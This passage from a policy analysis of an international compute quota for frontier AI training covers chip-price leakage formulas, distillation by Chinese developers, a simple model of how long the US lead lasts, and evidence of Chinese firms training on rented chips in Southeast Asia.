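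A fairly small amount of money could offset a large share of the reduction in training under a cap. Suppose investors who would otherwise have backed a licensee paid for a cluster of 100,000 chips in a non-member, and its owner used it only for frontier training. If each chip sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, as an H100 can, the cluster could do about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year. That would offset nearly a third of a 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP reduction among members.

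Staff may matter more than money if rivals already have chips but do not use them well. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) contrasts hardware with data and algorithms, which are easy to share and therefore hard for governments to control. An engineer who takes a job in a non-member country brings years of experience with large training runs. That could make the models trained there more capable without necessarily increasing the amount of computing, so the leakage rate might not reflect the move.

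In the extreme case, a developer gives up its licence and moves its headquarters abroad. A regime that defined licensees by where they are incorporated would be easy to escape this way. The regime could instead define them by where their main owners, senior staff or data centres are, though a company with enough to gain could move these too.

### The cap makes chips cheaper for others

The fuel-price channel is the largest source of leakage in most models of carbon pricing, and AI chip prices could cause leakage in a similar way. Licensees that are not allowed to use chips for training will buy fewer of them. Chipmakers then have to cut output, lower their prices or both, and at lower prices other customers buy more. How much more depends on the elasticities of supply and demand, which are the percentage changes in the quantities produced and bought when the price changes by 1%.

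Chip buyers fall into three groups. Licensees buy chips for the training that the quota restricts. Buyers in non-member countries account for a share θ of world demand, and their demand has an elasticity of a (taken as a positive number). The third group buys chips in member countries for uses that the quota doesn't restrict, mainly running finished models for customers. This group accounts for a share φ of world demand, with an elasticity of b. The supply of chips has an elasticity of e.

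Now let the quota reduce licensees' purchases by x, measured as a fraction of the whole market, and let the price fall by a fraction q as a result. Chipmakers reduce their output by eq, non-members buy aθq more, and members' unrestricted users buy bφq more. These three changes together must account for all the chips that the licensees no longer want:

x = eq + aθq + bφq, and therefore q = x ÷ (e + aθ + bφ).

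The leakage rate L is the extra amount that non-members buy, aθq, divided by the reduction x:

L = aθ ÷ (e + aθ + bφ).

With a = b = 1, θ = 0.2, φ = 0.5 and e = 1, the leakage rate is 0.2 ÷ 1.7, or about 12%. In a market of 10 million chips, a cap that cut demand by 1 million chips would lower the price by about 6%. Non-members would buy roughly 120,000 more chips, members' unrestricted users would buy 290,000 more, and chipmakers would produce 590,000 fewer. If supply were completely fixed (e = 0), the price would fall by about 14% and other buyers would take all 1 million chips. About 290,000 would go to non-members, a leakage rate of 29%.

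All these inputs are invented. A serious estimate would need an analysis of how elastic the global markets for compute and AI are, which Heim and colleagues called for in 2024. The formula also holds only for fairly small changes, and a strict quota could be a very large change. It is still useful for seeing which assumptions matter, as the following variations show.

| Assumptions | Leakage if e = 1 | Leakage if e = 0 |
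|---|---|---|
| Starting case (a = b = 1, θ = 0.2, φ = 0.5) | 12% | 29% |
| Non-members respond twice as strongly to price (a = 2) | 21% | 44% |
| Only a few countries join (θ = 0.9, φ = 0.05) | 46% | 95% |
| Members' other uses cannot grow (b = 0) | 17% | 100% |

A low value of e seems more realistic for the first few years. Sastry and colleagues describe the AI chip supply chain as highly inelastic, with a few companies dominating several key steps. Chip factories are also expensive to build, so their owners have good reason to keep them running when prices fall. In the longer run, chipmakers can respond to weaker demand by building fewer factories, which raises e and lowers the leakage rate.

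This matches the theory of carbon leakage. *Understanding Carbon Leakage* (Böhringer and Rosendahl, 2026) shows that leakage through the fuel market is smaller when fuel supply is more elastic and larger when fuel demand is more elastic. In the paper's simulations for the EU, this leakage exceeds leakage through lost competitiveness unless supply is quite elastic and demand quite inelastic.

If chip supply is fixed, someone will use every chip that the licensees give up. *Overlapping Climate Policies* (2021) describes a similar result under a fixed emissions cap, a "waterbed effect" of 100%: if power stations emit one tonne less, someone else in the system emits one tonne more. Not every chip leaks, however, because in the starting case most of the users who take up the chips are inside the member countries.

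The size of this domestic demand therefore matters, and it is probably large. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that answering 2.5 billion prompts a day, roughly what OpenAI was processing in 2025, takes around 10²⁷ FLOP a year, which they say is close to the compute needed to train one of the most advanced models. A licensee that already owns its chips could switch them from training to serving customers without selling any.

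Whether a compute cap could move training abroad depends on the form of the cap. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) distinguishes limits on the total number of operations from limits on the hardware a developer may have. If a regime capped training operations, developers in member countries could keep their chips and use them to run models. Under a hardware cap, they would have to do without those chips, and the leakage rate would rise to 17%, or to 100% if the chip supply were fixed. A hardware cap may be easier to verify, but it would send more chips abroad unless export controls stopped them.

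Small regimes are vulnerable to leakage through chip prices. *Carbon leakage in a small open economy* (2020) notes that the fuel-price effect may be important even when the country with the climate policy is small. The same is true of chips, because although a quota in a few small countries would lower the world price only slightly, nearly all the buyers who benefited would be outside the regime.

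The price of chips may not change if customers are already waiting for them. The best chips were in short supply in 2025, and if that continued, any that licensees gave up would go to the next customers in the queue. Leakage would then depend on which customers the seller chose to serve first and which it was allowed to serve, so the elasticities would be of little use for predicting it.

The formula measures leakage in chips rather than in training. Non-members would use some of the additional chips to run models, as members do. If half of the additional chips went into frontier training, the leakage rate for training would be about 6% in the starting case and 14% with fixed supply, assuming that licensees had used the same chips only for frontier training.

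It also leaves out the other channels, because it assumes that non-members buy more only when the price falls. New customers or new investors could lead them to want more chips even at the old price. If they wanted z additional chips for every chip that the quota freed, the total leakage rate would be

z + (1 − z)L.

With z = 0.2, leakage rises from 12% to 29% when e is 1, and from 29% to 43% when supply is fixed. If the quota covered only members' territory and licensees moved every affected run abroad, z would be 1 and leakage would be 100%, whatever the elasticities. Cheaper chips could also raise z by reducing rivals' costs and helping them win customers. Böhringer and Rosendahl find that the two main channels of carbon leakage reinforce each other.

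### Why a low leakage rate can mislead

A regime could have a modest leakage rate and still fail to hold back the most capable models. For example, if members do 80 units of frontier training a year and non-members do 20, a quota might cut the members' total to 60 and raise the non-members' total to 25. The leakage rate is then 5 ÷ 20, or 25%, and the world total falls by 15 units, which would be a respectable result for a climate policy.

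Suppose also that the members' largest run used 10 units before the quota and the non-members' largest used 4. The quota cuts the members' largest run to 5. Non-members add all 5 of their extra units to their largest run, which grows to 9.

| | Before the quota | After the quota |
|---|---|---|
| Members' total | 80 | 60 |
| Non-members' total | 20 | 25 |
| World total | 100 | 85 |
| Members' largest run | 10 | 5 |
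| Non-members' largest run | 4 | 9 |
| Largest run anywhere | 10 | 9 |

The largest run in the world has barely shrunk, and it now takes place outside the regime. If non-members had instead spread the 5 extra units over several small runs, the leakage rate would still have been 25%, but their largest run would have stayed at 4 units and the largest anywhere would have fallen from 10 to 5.

Frontier training could move abroad even if the leakage rate were zero. Non-members could keep their total compute at 20 units but merge two runs of 4 units into one run of 8. The quota would give them more reason to do this, because a run of 8 units would be the largest in the world under the quota but smaller than the members' largest run without it.

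Whether non-members could concentrate their compute like this depends on who owns it. Competing companies in different countries would not normally combine their chips, but one company or government with chips in many places might. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) predicts that training across distant data centres will become practical for at least some developers. Its example is 20 sites with 5,000 H100s each, which together would have as many chips as one site with 100,000. Better techniques for distributed training would remove a physical obstacle to very large runs outside the regime, but not the commercial obstacles.

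The differences in the example are also smaller than they look. Heim and colleagues write that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times the training compute of the previous one to improve meaningfully. On that scale, a cut from 10 units to 5 is only about a third of a generation, and a cut from 10 to 9 about a twentieth. A quota would have to cut the largest run by about 90 percent to set capabilities back a full generation, and a non-member would then need far less compute to overtake the members.

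### Total compute or the largest run

Climate policy can rely on total emissions because every tonne of carbon does the same damage. Christoph warns that the analogy between carbon and compute has limits because "Compute is not harm". The danger comes from what the finished model can do and how people use it, not from the training run itself.

One reason to look at the largest training run is that new dangerous abilities will probably appear first in the most capable model. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats the link between a model's training compute and its capabilities and risks as the most important reason to regulate by compute, though perhaps also the most controversial. A single model may be enough to cause great harm. Sastry and colleagues point out that running a model takes much less compute than training it, so if someone publishes or steals the weights, others can use the model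 without the compute needed to train it.

According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*, the stated aim of a US rule, since withdrawn, was to keep a middle group of countries at least a generation behind the frontier. The rule set the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP. One large training run in those countries could defeat such a policy, even if total training there hardly grew.

However, the largest training run is not always the most dangerous. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls compute a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. A less experienced company might use 9 units of compute to train a model that is less capable than one a rival trained with 5.

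Total compute is the better measure for risks that grow with the number of developers and models. If every large run had an independent 1% chance of causing a serious accident, ten runs would have an almost 10% chance of causing at least one, and it would make little difference which run was the largest. Totals also include the smaller experiments through which developers discover better algorithms. But *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* examined how many known techniques researchers could still have discovered under caps of different sizes, and concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, though some caps set at a tenth to a hundredth of the compute used for frontier models in 2025 might. A fall in total training would therefore not guarantee a similar fall in the rate of discovery.

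Using total compute also has a practical advantage. Members could estimate a non-member's total from chip sales and the power consumption of its data centres. The size of its largest training run would be harder to estimate, because it depends on how a developer schedules those chips, and a developer outside the regime has no duty to report this to members.

Despite these problems, the largest run anywhere is the more relevant of the two measures for a regime that wants to slow the most capable systems. Under this measure, members face a difficult choice in designing the cap. They could use their 60 units to keep one run of 10 and cut back the smaller ones. Their run would then remain the largest in the world, ahead of the non-members' run of 9, but the quota would not have reduced the size of the largest run. If members instead cut their own largest run to 5, they slow the frontier only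 while nobody outside the regime can exceed 5.

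## Whether slowing members also slows outsiders

A compute quota regime might also slow companies outside it. They learn a lot from the most advanced developers, and if those developers are the regime's licensees, a quota leaves outsiders with less to learn from. Technology spillovers can similarly make carbon leakage negative. For AI, nearly all the evidence comes from American developers and the Chinese developers trailing them, so it applies most directly to a regime that the United States joins and China does not.

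### What outsiders learn from the leaders

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and keeps up with much less effort. The best-known way to do this in AI is distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model millions of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. If the answers include the stronger model's reasoning, the developer's model can learn the method as well as the result.

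Distillation lets a follower avoid much of the cost of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training reinforces the attempts that succeed. American developers have no better model to copy. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, they now use more than half of their computing for reinforcement learning and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024. The article also describes an experiment in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because both models were DeepSeek's own, the experiment is evidence that distillation works, but it doesn't show how much anyone has taken from American companies.

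Methods also spread through gossip, researchers who change jobs, and published hints that other developers can work from. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, although little public information was available. Followers can also save money by waiting. ChinaTalk explains that leading developers pay a premium for new datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning, and that the sellers often offer them to others much more cheaply months later.

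Simply knowing that something is possible can also help. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, saying that after one developer makes a breakthrough, others put serious effort into repeating it. Several companies built reasoning models after OpenAI released the first one, o1. In AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, an unnamed source says that DeepSeek would probably be working on self-driving cars if ChatGPT had not convinced the company's chief executive that language models were a good bet.

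An open-weight model gives outsiders even more, because they can take its parameters and train them further. At present, though, the rest of the world gets such models largely from China. Mozilla found that seven of the ten most used models on the marketplace OpenRouter in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models, according to *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* in Tom's Hardware. A quota on American companies would not restrict these models, and developers in other countries could keep building on them.

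### How much of their progress depends on the leaders

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project argued that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal. It put the American lead at about 4–8 months but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. That is roughly twice as long as Scher and colleagues expected for a similar pause.

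The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has made a more detailed estimate, which ChinaTalk explains. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP estimated that distillation closes about 6.5 months of that gap. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* likens this to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following somewhat higher, since distillation is only one way to do it.

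The starting figures are uncertain. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the American compute advantage at about nine to one, while AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* uses five to one. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with a lead of one to two years. On that estimate, copying or Chinese ingenuity would have to explain more of China's present position.

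Gavin Leech, an independent researcher, tried to separate these two explanations for a single model. Soon after the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in 2026, he published a rough estimate of how much each of several factors had contributed to its performance. *America First* discusses two such factors, training on the output of American models and the skill of Chinese teams, some of whose techniques American developers have adopted. The essay concludes from Leech's breakdown that slowing American companies would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere, but it calls the argument speculative, and its author does not know how confident Leech would be. The author would like someone to measure what proportion of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models.

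Anthropic makes some of the strongest claims about distillation. Its paper *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese developers have stayed close by getting around chip controls and by creating thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the output of American models. The company believes the United States and its allies might secure a lead of 12–24 months if governments stopped both practices. In September it reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. It attributes 151 million messages over three months to Alibaba alone.

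Anthropic has a commercial interest in these claims. It sells the models that these firms copy, competes with their cheaper products, and wants a law to make clear that such distillation is illegal. Several leading Chinese developers deny that their progress depends on distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. But Anthropic's new defences may cost it 5–7% of its revenue, and it would be unlikely to give that up if it did not take the threat seriously. The message counts may well be right, but they only measure how much the Chinese firms took, so they don't show how many months distillation saved them.

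### A simple model of the lead

A rough model uses three numbers. Outsiders' best AI model today matches members' best from G months ago. A quota slows members to a fraction p of their former pace. A share s of outsiders' progress slows in proportion to members' progress, and the rest continues as before.

Let one unit of progress be what either side achieved in a month before the quota. Members now advance by p units a month and outsiders by sp + (1 − s). The lead therefore shrinks each month by

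sp + (1 − s) − p = (1 − s)(1 − p),

and it lasts

G ÷ [(1 − s)(1 − p)] months.

With G = 6 and p = 0.5, the lead lasts 12 months if s = 0 and 24 months if s = 0.5. If s = 1, the lead never ends, because outsiders slow down as much as members do.

The same formula shows how much time members can gain. Each month under the quota puts them 1 − p months behind their old path, so their total delay by the time outsiders draw level is G ÷ (1 − s). This total doesn't depend on p, so it is the same whether members slow down slightly for a long time or sharply for a short time. With G = 6 months, the delay is 6 months if s = 0 and 12 months if s = 0.5.

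An s of about 0.5 would fit both estimates above. The AI Futures Project's figures imply this value if the lead is 6 months, the middle of its range, because China would then take 12 months to catch up during a complete halt (p = 0). IFP's figures imply it if copying always halves the distance by which outsiders would otherwise trail. If copying instead gives outsiders a fixed head start of 6.5 months, s is zero until they catch up with members. Both estimates partly reflect judgement, and neither is firm enough to settle the value of s.

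The model leaves out the delay before the members' slowdown affects outsiders. Companies that trail by six months have not yet absorbed the members' newest models and methods, so they could continue at full speed for a while. If that lasted six months, the lead in the middle case would last 18 months instead of 24.

It also leaves out the customers, engineers and chips that a quota might push abroad. If these raised outsiders' pace by 0.1 units a month, the lead would last about 17 months instead of 24. Even with s = 1, it would end after five years.

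A compute quota affects p only indirectly. ChinaTalk points out that each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its compute falls behind by less than that share suggests. On IFP's scale, where a factor of 16 in compute corresponds to 13 months, halving members' compute would set them back once, by about three months. To keep their pace at half its former level, a quota would have to limit the growth of their compute every year.

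The share s would probably not stay constant either, because outsiders have less to copy as they get closer. Parrack estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. An outsider with nothing left to copy would then advance at about 53% of the members' old pace, so members who slowed to half that pace would lose the last part of their lead very slowly. But the assumption of steady progress is doubtful if AI systems increasingly help to build their successors, because either side could then speed up suddenly.

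Slower progress abroad also need not mean negative leakage, which requires outsiders to do less frontier training than they otherwise would. With weaker models to distil, a Chinese developer might drop some planned runs as no longer worthwhile. Or it might make up for the missing data with more reinforcement learning of its own, which takes more compute. In that case, leakage measured in FLOP would be positive even though outsiders' models improved more slowly.

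### How far behind outsiders are

Most published estimates of the lag measure how long ago the leaders were at the followers' current level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking lag from the time followers will need to reach today's frontier, which is a forecast and more uncertain. G in the model is the backward-looking lag.

Epoch AI compares Chinese and American models on an index that combines many tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has compared open-weight Chinese models with closed frontier ones. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* describes this comparison but does not mention that AISI's figure covers only cyber tasks. Mozilla compared open and closed models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports an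 analysis by Håvard Tveit Ihle, of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, who separated tests with published questions from those with secret ones.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models | 7 on average, with a range of 4–14 |
| AISI | Chinese open-weight and closed frontier models | 4–7, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models | 4.4 |
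| Tveit Ihle, published questions | Chinese and American models | 4–6 |
| Tveit Ihle, secret questions | Chinese and American models | 8–10 |

The estimates for secret questions are probably closer to the truth, because developers can train their models, perhaps unintentionally, on questions that resemble published ones. The lag may also have grown since these measurements. Late in 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that stronger defences against distillation and tighter rules on renting chips abroad could increase it to about nine months. With members at half speed and s = 0.5, outsiders would catch up after 16 months if the lag were four months, and after three years if it were nine.

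### Amodei's argument from the lead

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that how far democracies can slow down is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes" (quoted in Qian, *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*). If American companies slow down by more than that lead, he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to pull ahead.

Taken literally, this is the model with s = 0, where the total delay cannot exceed the lag. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. With Epoch AI's average lag of seven months, members could gain only seven months if outsiders kept their pace, but 14 months, which is within Amodei's range, if half of outsiders' progress depended on members.

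The lead is also hard to define. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei does not specify which capabilities the lead concerns or how a small advantage in one model would become military domination. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be to slow down comfortably, and nobody had a clear answer. American companies also benefit from the idea of a race. Amodei uses it while arguing for a slower pace, but Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies have used it for years to resist regulation and win military contracts.

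Some of the people Qian met wanted stricter chip controls and measures against distillation before a slowdown, so that a larger lead would make it safer. Measures against distillation might gain less time than they expect. If distillation stopped, the lag might grow from 6.5 months towards IFP's 13, but outsiders' progress would no longer depend on the members' pace. In the model, members would have a larger lead throughout but no extra time, because the total delay is 13 months either way (6.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5) with distillation and 13 ÷ (1 − 0) without it).

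The AI Futures Project points out that members could also speed up again if outsiders came close. This is easier under a national law than under a treaty. Miotti and Wasil's treaty requires six months' notice, during which the lead of members at half speed would shrink by another 1.5 months if s = 0.5, or by three months if s = 0. A government would therefore have to give notice while it was still ahead.

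### Independent progress, theft and unreleased models

Outsiders may depend on the leaders less than these estimates suggest. DeepSeek developed a more efficient version of attention, the part of a model that relates words to one another. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin. Mozilla estimates that the length of the tasks that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. A follower that copied with a constant delay would not gain on the leader like this, but one that was getting better at copying might. Mozilla promotes open models, so its comparison may slightly favor them.

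ChinaTalk doubts that efficiency explains much of Chinese developers' progress. Developers with more compute can run more experiments, so they should find more improvements, and Chinese discoveries also help American companies. But outsiders could adapt if the leaders slowed down. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has already banned its AI division from distilling other companies' models. According to a Chinese outlet's paraphrase, he thinks that copying Anthropic's Claude can keep closing the gap but will hardly ever lead to overtaking it. More decisions like this would lower s, though they would take time to produce results. If Zhang is right, companies that only copy could draw level with members but not gain the lead that Amodei fears.

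If a government stole the weights of the members' best model, its lag would shrink to almost nothing at once, and members held to half speed would soon be behind. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" while such theft remains possible, and cites RAND, a research organisation, for the view that frontier developers are not on track to protect themselves against a state. He and the AI Futures Project see the risk of theft as a reason to slow down, since companies could use the time to improve their security and there would be less worth stealing in the meantime. The extra time helps only if companies use it that way, and a quota does not require them to. A thief who succeeded early in the slowdown would gain all the months that members had hoped to use.

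The American lead may be larger than public models indicate. Epoch AI dates models by their public release, but ChinaTalk adds two months to the lag because Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. Outsiders can distil only the models they can reach, so a gap in releases slows them, rather than a gap in training. If American companies held finished models back for another six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new material to distil, even if American training continued at full speed. A compute quota might at first slow training without slowing releases, because licensees could still release models they had already finished, and outsiders would go on learning from those for several months.

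## Evidence that AI training moves across borders

How much training a quota could push abroad depends on what computing capacity non-member countries have and how easily developers can access it. Chinese developers offer the closest thing to a natural experiment, because they began training advanced models abroad after the United States restricted chip sales to China.

### Where the chips are

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, about 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States, about 10% to China (including chips China makes itself), and the remaining 18% to all other countries. If past purchases are a rough guide, θ, the non-members' share of world demand in the chip-price model, would be about 0.28 for a regime consisting of the United States alone, 0.18 if China also joined, and at least 0.82 if neither joined.

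Ownership of AI computing capacity is about as concentrated as its location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But Epoch AI cautions that most frontier developers do not own the chips they train on. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that many large systems are available remotely through cloud services, so users can be in a different country from the chips.

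The Gulf states have the most ambitious AI plans among the countries that might stay outside a regime. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025) describes two agreements that the Trump administration announced in May 2025. One includes a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi and would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The other includes more than $80 billion of AI investment between American and Saudi companies. These plans have since become riskier. In April 2026, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz, caused by the war in Iran, could slow data centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

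Southeast Asia has less ambitious plans but more capacity already in use. Malaysia has about 1.4 gigawatts of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*, and Singapore about 1.6, according to the same newspaper's *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. Their combined capacity equals about 5% of the 56 gigawatts expected in the United States by the end of 2026. That is very little compared with the needs of all American developers, but it could be enough for one or two of them to do a frontier training run.

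### Chinese developers in Southeast Asia

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. But until a new rule in November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent the same chips in a third country. Jacobs, in *Alibaba and ByteDance are moving AI training offshore*, cites a November 2025 Financial Times report that several large Chinese companies were doing so by leasing clusters from non-Chinese operators. According to the report, the shift had accelerated since April 2025, when Washington tightened its controls on the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, writes that Alibaba and ByteDance "seem to have primarily relied on" rented chips in Southeast Asia to train their most advanced models.

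The best-documented project is that of ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. The Decoder's *Bytedance secures access to Nvidia Blackwell cluster in Malaysia* relays a Wall Street Journal report that ByteDance planned to use about 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia, with the hardware costing more than $2.5 billion. The chips would belong to Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company that had been leasing older Nvidia chips to ByteDance in Malaysia since February 2025. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes two larger attempts, both of which failed.

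| Company | What it did or tried to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and ByteDance | Trained their latest models on rented chips in Singapore and Malaysia | Unnamed people with direct knowledge of the projects |
| ByteDance | Planned to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia | Press report; Aolani said that it followed export rules |
| Tencent | Arranged to lease 100,000 chips from Oracle for five years | Press report; Oracle cancelled the lease in November 2026 |
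| Alibaba and ByteDance | Applied to buy 1.12 million H200 chips for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand | Disclosure by the US House of Representatives; officials returned the applications without a decision |
| DeepSeek | Continued to train in China | Unnamed people who know its operations |

Estimates of how much computing capacity China uses remotely vary, but all are large. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports that the think tank IFP expected remote access to provide about 24% of China's computing capacity by the end of 2026 and 31% a year later, with three quarters of the foreign data centres in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* gives IFP's figures in H100-equivalents, which count each chip as the number of H100s with the same peak speed. By this measure, China has remote access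 to about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, out of a total of 4.6 million, and would have 2.8 million out of 8.8 million by the end of 2027.

ChinaTalk puts the share slightly lower, at about a fifth of China's total. But rented chips tend to be in bigger clusters than domestic ones, so they account for a third of the capacity China can use for frontier training, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. At the H100 speed assumed earlier, they could do about 1.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a year, enough for 150 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies use some of this capacity to serve customers, so the actual number of runs must be much smaller.

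These estimates rest on thin evidence. Cloud companies rarely disclose their customers, and Malaysian law does not require data centres to do so. People in the industry think that about half of Malaysia's capacity serves the Chinese market, although Nvidia requires its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. Three sites in Johor, Malaysia, hold about 94% of the foreign capacity that Epoch AI tracks at sites with apparent Chinese tenants, and ChinaTalk describes those tenants only as "likely Chinese". In April 2026 ChinaTalk estimated that remote access made up more than a third of China's capacity, then lowered the estimate to a fifth because of a new model. Its earlier article, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, named remote access as one of the two largest unknowns.

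The other unknown was smuggling, which brings chips to the developer, so training stays in the developer's country. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. A country that hosts training for foreign developers can also be a transit point for smuggled chips. The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte confirmed that a server rack with 72 restricted Nvidia chips, found in a Shanghai data centre, had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia.

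A leakage rate would be the share of the chips lost to the controls that Chinese companies replaced abroad. IFP's 24% has a different denominator, and the right one is unknown because nobody knows how many chips these companies would have bought without the controls. One million H100-equivalents abroad would replace a fifth of the loss if the controls had reduced the companies' chips at home by 5 million, but half if the reduction had been 2 million. The numerator is also uncertain, because ByteDance earns about a quarter of its revenue outside China and would probably have wanted some chips near those customers even without the controls.

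### Scarce chips or lighter rules

Chinese companies moved training abroad mainly to get chips, after US restrictions tightened in April 2025. An executive at a data-centre company in Singapore called the move "an obvious choice" for customers who wanted to use the newest hardware legally. DeepSeek had built up a large stock of Nvidia chips before the restrictions, which is reportedly why it didn't need to move. The Information later reported that it also used thousands of smuggled chips. In November 2026, Chinese companies tried to reserve Nvidia capacity abroad because they feared that Washington would restrict remote access, according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity*.

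None of these accounts mentions stricter AI safety rules in China as a reason to leave, but Chinese industrial policy may have played a small part. Lee, in *Chinese AI giants bypass US chip curbs with Southeast Asian compute hubs*, reports that Beijing had ordered domestic firms to stop using foreign hardware to develop models. A company that preferred Nvidia's chips would then have had a reason to train abroad even if it could have bought them at home. Some of the growth also has ordinary commercial causes. Caixin's *AI Computing Boom Drives Data Center Expansion Across Asia-Pacific* (2026) says that technology companies want computing capacity close to their users, and CAICT, a Chinese research institute, lists laws on where companies must store data among the main reasons for the region's growth.

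The case is still relevant to a compute quota because chip controls, like a quota, limit quantity rather than just raise costs. Faced with such a limit, the largest Chinese companies moved some of their most important training abroad within months, without moving their headquarters or, as far as anyone has reported, most of their staff.

The comparison with a quota regime is inexact for two reasons. First, the Chinese government tolerated, and sometimes encouraged, its companies' training abroad. A licensee that moved a run abroad would be evading its own government's policy, and that government could punish the company, its managers or its other businesses. Second, Malaysian data centres could offer Chinese customers the newest Nvidia chips because the United States allowed Nvidia to sell them to Malaysia. The United States might not allow this if it belonged to a quota regime. The Chinese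 case is therefore good evidence that developers can run large training jobs from another country, but weaker evidence that licensees would have the opportunity to do so.

### Whether carbon prices move data centres

*Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?* (Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues, 2025) examined whether emissions trading could push AI computing out of Europe. The Swiss consultancy INFRAS and the Roegen Centre for Sustainability carried out the study for the German Environment Agency, using company reports, published forecasts and interviews. The researchers knew of no earlier study of carbon leakage from data centres.

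Computing can move abroad in two ways. An operator can quickly send a particular job to an existing data centre in another country. Or a company can build its next data centre in a country with cheaper electricity, which takes years but moves much more computing.

For the first route, the researchers calculated an upper limit. They started with an estimate that AI used 43 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity worldwide in 2024, and assumed that half went to training. They assumed that 60% of training could move, because it is usually not urgent and can run far from users, along with 40% of inference (running finished models). That gives 21.5 TWh of movable work. But the work also needs idle chips at its destination. The experts they interviewed thought that AI chips were busy at least 80% of the time, which left about 20% of capacity, or 8.6 TWh, spare. This spare capacity limits the total,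 so at most a fifth of AI computing could have moved in 2024.

The same method gives a limit of 60.8 TWh in 2028, again a fifth of the total. The report puts the movable work in that year at 138.3 TWh, but its stated assumptions give about 120 TWh, apparently because the shares for training and inference were swapped. The discrepancy doesn't change the result, since spare capacity is still the tighter limit. The assumptions are the weak point, because the researchers found no measurements of how much training or inference can move.

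This calculation leaves out a way for a large cloud company to move training abroad without any spare capacity. Even if all its data centres were busy, the company could move inference from those in non-member countries to those in member countries, where a quota on training would not restrict it, and use the foreign chips for training. Schmid and colleagues note that most AI applications can tolerate long distances. In an early experiment, a video connection of 27,000 kilometres easily stayed within the 300 milliseconds that a natural conversation allows. Network congestion and data-protection law would limit such swaps, but a licensee with many foreign data centres could probably move at least one frontier run this way.

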